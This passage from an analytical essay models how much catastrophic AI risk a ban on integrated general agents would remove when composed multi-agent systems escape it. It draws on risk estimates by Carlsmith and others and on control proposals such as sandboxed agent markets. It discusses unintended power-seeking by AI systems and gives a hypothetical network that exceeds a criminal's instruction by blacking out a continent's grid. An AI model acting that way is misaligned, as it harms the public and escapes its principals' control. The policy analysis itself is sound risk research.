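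Wording such as "can easily be modified" is meant to combine the benefits of both tests. The regulator examines a model but asks what it would do inside a readily available scaffold. Aguirre applies the same idea in proposing lighter liability for "passive" AI, which must remain unable to act alone even after modest modification. He gave GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy, but recent models do far better in similar scaffolds. As models improve, this wording would cover nearly every capable general model and become the strict narrow-only rule that Aguirre wanted to avoid. The wording still wouldn't cover a narrow predictor that becomes dangerous only alongside many others, since no easy change to the predictor alone would make it general.

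The draft treaty is instead meant to keep components weak enough that combinations of them stay weak. The orchestration experiments partly support this approach, because most of the systems' ability came from the best model they could call. However, the treaty would leave existing models in use, including 50 to 100 that had exceeded its training limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than computation, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also focus on training because, in August 2025, running existing models seemed unlikely to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Teams of agents have since produced long computer-checked proofs in days, so that assumption is much weaker now. By the treaty's reasoning, models that can do serious research would also require controls on how people run them.

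Aguirre doesn't rely on computing limits alone either. He concedes that unless a limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. His separate limit on running speed is $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, which he equates to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a network that runs one shop would need.

Liability can apply to a composed system even if no regulator has identified it. Aguirre proposes that everyone responsible for a highly autonomous, general and capable system be jointly liable for the harm it causes, whether or not they were at fault. If the shop's network caused damage, the victims could sue any of the companies involved, and those companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. Each supplier would therefore have a reason to ask what its part will be connected to. But a court can't compensate anyone for human extinction,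 and Aguirre accepts that preventing large-scale risks will ultimately require regulation.

Aguirre and the bill's sponsors both propose licensing deployments, which would apply before any harm occurs. A licence for the shop's network could list the tools it may use and require a new review when that list changes. Licensing would work well for a company selling a finished product, but much less well for a shopkeeper who connects a downloadable model to a payment account at home.

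Regulators could also control the connections between agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade services in a market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they affected real systems. The market's operator could then limit what a network does without deciding whether it counts as one agent or fifty. But these limits would work only if developers used the market, and agents already trade data and services on the open internet.

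## Calculating the covered share

A rule's covered share depends on which composed systems its wording stops, how much of the risk comes from those systems, and what people build once integrated agents are illegal.

The total estimated risk, $T$, has three parts:

- $G$ is the risk from integrated general agents. It includes the tool-using loop, whose planning and knowledge are mainly in one model.
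- $C$ is the risk from composed systems, such as the orchestrated network.
- $N$ is the risk that needs no AI agent, such as a person designing a pathogen with narrow tools.

Suppose, for illustration, that $T$ is 10 percentage points, with $G = 5$, $C = 2$ and $N = 3$. Someone who classifies composed systems as agents would attribute 7 points to agents, while someone who classifies them as collections of tools would attribute 5. The total is 10 points either way, because renaming a system doesn't change what it might do. The name affects only the share of the total that each person would credit to a ban on agents, 70% or 50%. Both figures would be wrong if the ban's text stopped half of the composed systems.

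### The formula

Let $e$ be the fraction of composed-system risk that the rule stops. Let $d$ be the fraction of $G$ that would come back through composed systems if the rule banned integrated agents and did nothing about their replacements.

The rule removes all of $G$ and a fraction $e$ of $C$. But some people who can no longer use integrated agents turn to composed systems, which would bring back $dG$. The rule stops a fraction $e$ of these replacements too, so the risk that actually comes back is $d(1-e)G$. Subtracting this from the risk removed, and dividing by the total, gives

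$$\text{covered share} = \frac{G\,(1-d(1-e)) + eC}{T}$$

The table applies the formula to the illustrative figures.

| What the rule does | $e$ | $d$ | Points removed | Covered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all composed systems | 1 | Any value | 5 + 2 = 7 | 70% |
| Stops none, and nobody switches to them | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Stops none, and 40% of $G$ comes back | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 30% |
| Stops half, and 40% of $G$ would come back if unchecked | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 50% |

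A share of 50% can therefore mean that the rule doesn't cover composed systems and nobody switches to them, or that people do switch and the rule covers half of what they build.

Collecting the terms that contain $e$ shows how much depends on the treatment of composed systems:

$$\text{covered share} = \frac{G(1-d) + e\,(C + dG)}{T}$$

As $e$ rises from 0 to 1, the share rises by $(C + dG)/T$. With $d = 0.4$, this is $(2 + 2)/10$, or 40 percentage points, which matches the increase from 30% to 70% in the table. If nobody switched, the increase would be 20 points. Displacement doubles it here because the replacements are also composed systems.

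### Displacement from integrated agents to composed systems

Any value of $d$ is a guess about incentives. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect people to build APS systems: planning and strategic awareness are useful, training general planners may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, and these abilities may develop in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants them.

He gives most weight to usefulness, which is also the reason most likely to still apply after a ban. The tasks people want AI to do would still have what he calls "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes", and a company could fill them with an orchestrator and some specialists. If people built planners only because current training methods made them cheap, a ban might lead them to switch to systems that don't plan at all.

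The fraction $d$ measures risk rather than the number of people who switch. It equals $s \times r$, where $s$ is the fraction of the agents' work that moves to composed systems and $r$ is how dangerous a composed system is compared with an integrated agent doing the same work. If 80% of the work moves and the replacements are half as dangerous, $d$ is 0.4. A fall in the chance of power-seeking from 40% to 30% would suggest that the replacements are three-quarters as dangerous, which would make $d$ 0.6. With $e = 0$, the covered share in the example would then be 20% instead of 30%.

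$d$ can also be low while $r$ is high. If nearly everyone switched to collections of specialised systems that don't form an APS system, a possibility Carlsmith allows for, $d$ would still be close to zero. But $r$ could be above 1 if the replacements were hastily assembled networks that nobody had tested as a whole. If all the work moved to networks 20% more dangerous than the agents they replaced, and the rule stopped none of them, the covered share would be −10%, meaning that the rule had increased the risk.

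### Published attempts to divide risk by agency

The formula needs values for $G$, $C$ and $N$, but classifications of AI risk by agency tend not to include probabilities. The most detailed, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, arranges several dozen catastrophes in a grid. One axis is the AI's power, from today's narrow systems to an AI that controls the world or spreads through the galaxy. The other is the source of agency, which may be people, the AI, the relationship between them, many interacting agents, or nothing.

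Some of Turchin and Denkenberger's categories fit the formula well. A command error that sends a robotic army against people belongs in $N$ if the robots only follow orders, and an AI that kills people to dominate the world belongs in $G$ if it is a single integrated system. Composed systems have no category of their own, and the category for many agents also includes unemployment and a cold war between two AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities to future work.

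Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, codes six risks by whether they come from people or AI. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are a human risk, and sudden loss of control is an AI risk. The other four (cyberattacks, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict) are "variable". A separate column shows whether a risk involves one agent or several, and Chin classifies only gradual loss of control as involving several. Chin assigns no probabilities either, and anyone who added them would still have to divide the four variable risks between agents and people.

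For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 language models for the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe. On average, the models chose rogue AI in 88% of their answers, an AI race in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none. The 88% should not be used as rogue AI's share of the risk, because each answer names only the most likely cause. If every model thought that rogue AI accounted for 40% of the risk and the other three causes for 20% each, all of them would choose rogue AI, and the result would be 100%.

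The categories don't separate agents from tools either. The prompt's examples of malicious use included deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents, and its description of an AI race included ceding control to AIs. The models' training data probably also included much of the human debate, so their answers aren't independent evidence about it.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the scenario survey

Carlsmith's estimate is the easier one to put into the formula because it counts only unintended power-seeking by APS systems, so $N = 0$. He doesn't divide it between integrated agents and composed systems, so any split is an assumption. The table below shows results for two splits, with composed systems accounting for half of the risk in one and a fifth in the other.

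The covered share depends only on the proportions, so it is the same for his original estimate of 5.1% as for his later figure of over 10%, provided the proportions haven't changed. But a covered share of 65% would remove 3.3 percentage points from an estimate of 5.1% and 6.5 from one of 10%.

Clarke and colleagues' *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked only how an AI catastrophe would happen if there were one, which is all the formula requires. The mean answers are easier to use than the medians because they can add up to 100%. The means for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%, and the mean for "other" was 25%. Taking 15% for each named scenario makes the total 100%.

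The following assumptions turn the scenarios into the three parts:

- The superintelligence and influence-seeking scenarios involve integrated agents, so $G$ is 30%.
- The scenario about easy-to-measure goals involves composed systems, so $C$ is 15%.
- War and misuse need no AI agent, so they add 30% to $N$.
- The 25% for "other" either belongs entirely to $N$ or divides in the same proportions as the named scenarios.

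All the rows use $d = 0.4$.

| Estimate and assumption | Rule stops no composed systems | Stops half | Stops all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, half the risk from composed systems | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| Carlsmith, a fifth from composed systems | 48% | 74% | 100% |
| Survey, "other" needs no agent | 18% | 32% | 45% |
| Survey, "other" divides like the rest | 24% | 42% | 60% |

The assumption that the war and misuse scenarios need no agent is probably the least certain one about the survey. A malicious person might want a general agent because it can act without help. If agents were essential to a third of those two scenarios, 10 points would move from $N$ to $G$, and the 32% in the table would rise to about 40%. The survey also dates from 2020, before anyone sold such agents.

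### Covering an agents-only estimate

Carlsmith's estimate covers only part of AI risk, and the percentages in his rows are shares of that part. The 100% in those rows would therefore not mean that a rule had removed all AI risk.

Eli Lifland estimates 30% for the six premises and roughly 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. A rule that removed the whole 30% would cover 100% of the agents-only estimate but 75–86% of his total.

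Carlsmith's allowance of one or two extra points for other power-seeking catastrophes covers APS systems that someone builds out of scientific curiosity or deploys even though they look unattractive, as well as power-seeking by systems that don't qualify as APS. A ban on agents might prevent some of these catastrophes, so not all of the allowance belongs in $N$.

Other estimates combine the risk from agents with the risk from misuse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, giving a 10–25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. His estimate includes both the risk of a fault in the model and the risk from people, organisations and states. Without separate figures for the two, nobody can calculate how much of the total a ban on agents would cover.

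### When one event is both misuse and agent failure

Suppose a criminal tells an orchestrated network to black out one city, and the network disables a continent's power grid because that is the surest way to succeed. The disaster is both misuse, because the criminal wanted to cause harm, and an agent failure, because the network went far beyond its instructions. An analyst who counts it under both headings overstates the total.

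For example, if agent failure is involved in 7 points of risk and misuse in 5, with 2 points involving both, the total is $7 + 5 - 2 = 10$. Adding the two categories without subtracting the overlap would give 12, and a rule that stopped every agent would appear to cover 7/12 of the risk, or 58%. The true share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the 2 shared points would disappear along with the agents.

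Engineers use fault trees to trace a failure back to combinations of causes, which they join with AND and OR gates. If the blackout needs both a criminal and an agent that exceeds its instructions, the two causes meet at an AND gate, and removing the agent prevents the blackout. If the criminal could have done equal damage with narrow hacking tools, the agent and the tools meet at an OR gate, so the blackout could still happen without the agent. An analyst can therefore put a shared event in $N$ if it would still have happened without the agent, and in $G$ or $C$ otherwise.

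Few forecasts contain enough detail to calculate the covered share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that work on catastrophic AI risk usually expresses uncertainty through narratives and scenarios rather than explicit probabilities.

The problem also affects one of the largest sets of expert estimates. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave a 21.0% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities. The study notes that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. The experts put 18 risks above 10% each, which adds up to more than 180%, so the figures can't be shares of one total. The researchers didn't ask for the probability of at least one of these outcomes, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

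### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the illustrative case with $e = 0.5$, $d = 0.4$ and a covered share of 50%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Covered share |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of composed-system risk stopped, $e$ | 0 to 1 | 30% to 70% |
| Risk that needs no agent, $N$, with $G$ and $C$ in the same ratio | 6 points to 1 point | 29% to 64% |
| Displacement, $d$ | 1 to 0 | 35% to 60% |
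| Composed systems' part of the 7 points from agents, $C$ | 5 points to 1 point | 41% to 53% |

The result depends most on the fraction $e$ and nearly as much on $N$. It depends least on the boundary between integrated agents and composed systems, so an analyst who isn't sure whether a design belongs in $G$ or $C$ can usually leave that unresolved. Whether the rule would stop the design matters much more. Lawmakers also have more control over $e$ than over the other inputs, because they can change the rule's wording and the inspections.

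Whether $d$ or $e$ has the larger effect on the share can depend on their starting values. A small change in $e$ moves the share by $(C + dG)/T$ times that change, and a small change in $d$ moves it by $G(1-e)/T$ times that change. If the rule stops no composed systems and $d$ is 0.4, adding 0.1 to $d$ lowers the share by 5 points, while adding 0.1 to $e$ raises it by 4. Displacement is therefore the larger uncertainty for a rule that ignores composed systems, but it has no effect on the share if the rule catches all of them.

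### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the rule stops every integrated agent. A rule that classified only model weights would not cover the tool-using loop, and some people would break even a well-written rule. If the rule stopped only 90% of the risk from integrated agents, the covered share in the example would fall from 50% to 46%.

The calculation also uses the same $e$ for existing composed systems and for replacements. People who switch because of a ban may try harder to stay outside it, for example by splitting a network among several companies. If the rule caught half of the existing risk but only a fifth of the replacement risk, the share would be 44%. But strict enforcement against composed systems would make switching less attractive, so $d$ might fall as $e$ rose.

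A rule can also create risks. Carlsmith expects non-APS systems to help manage the danger from APS systems, but some defensive work, such as repairing software flaws faster than attackers find them, may need general agents. Turchin and Denkenberger include a category for catastrophes that happen because no AI existed to prevent them. If a ban added half a point of such risk, subtracting it from the amount removed would lower the illustrative share to 45%.

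Subtracting parts from a total is less accurate when the probabilities are large. Suppose agents and misuse each have an independent 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51%. Removing the agents leaves a 30% chance, so the rule covers 41% of the total rather than half, because misuse would still cause a catastrophe in some of the futures where agents would have caused one. With a 5% chance for each, the covered share would be about 49%, close enough to half that the error would hardly matter.

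The parts can affect one another even when they don't overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential outcomes that involve an earlier civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as gradual disempowerment. The two probabilities can be added without double counting, but competitive pressure can weaken safeguards in both cases. A narrow-only rule that reduced the pressure to release products early might lower $N$ as well as $G$, but the formula doesn't count the reduction in $N$.

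Forecasters could avoid the division into parts by estimating the total risk twice, once without the rule and once with it. The covered share is then the drop in risk divided by the first estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did something similar for a general package of "pragmatic mitigations". The experts' probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, a covered share of about 43%, and the figure for competition between AI developers fell from about 17% to 7%, or 58%. The researchers acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, because the package was described only briefly, so a question about a narrow-only rule would need to include the rule's text. Asking the same people for $G$, $C$, $N$, $d$ and $e$ would also reveal any mismatch between their totals and their reasoning, like the one in the superforecasters'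 answers to Carlsmith's premises.
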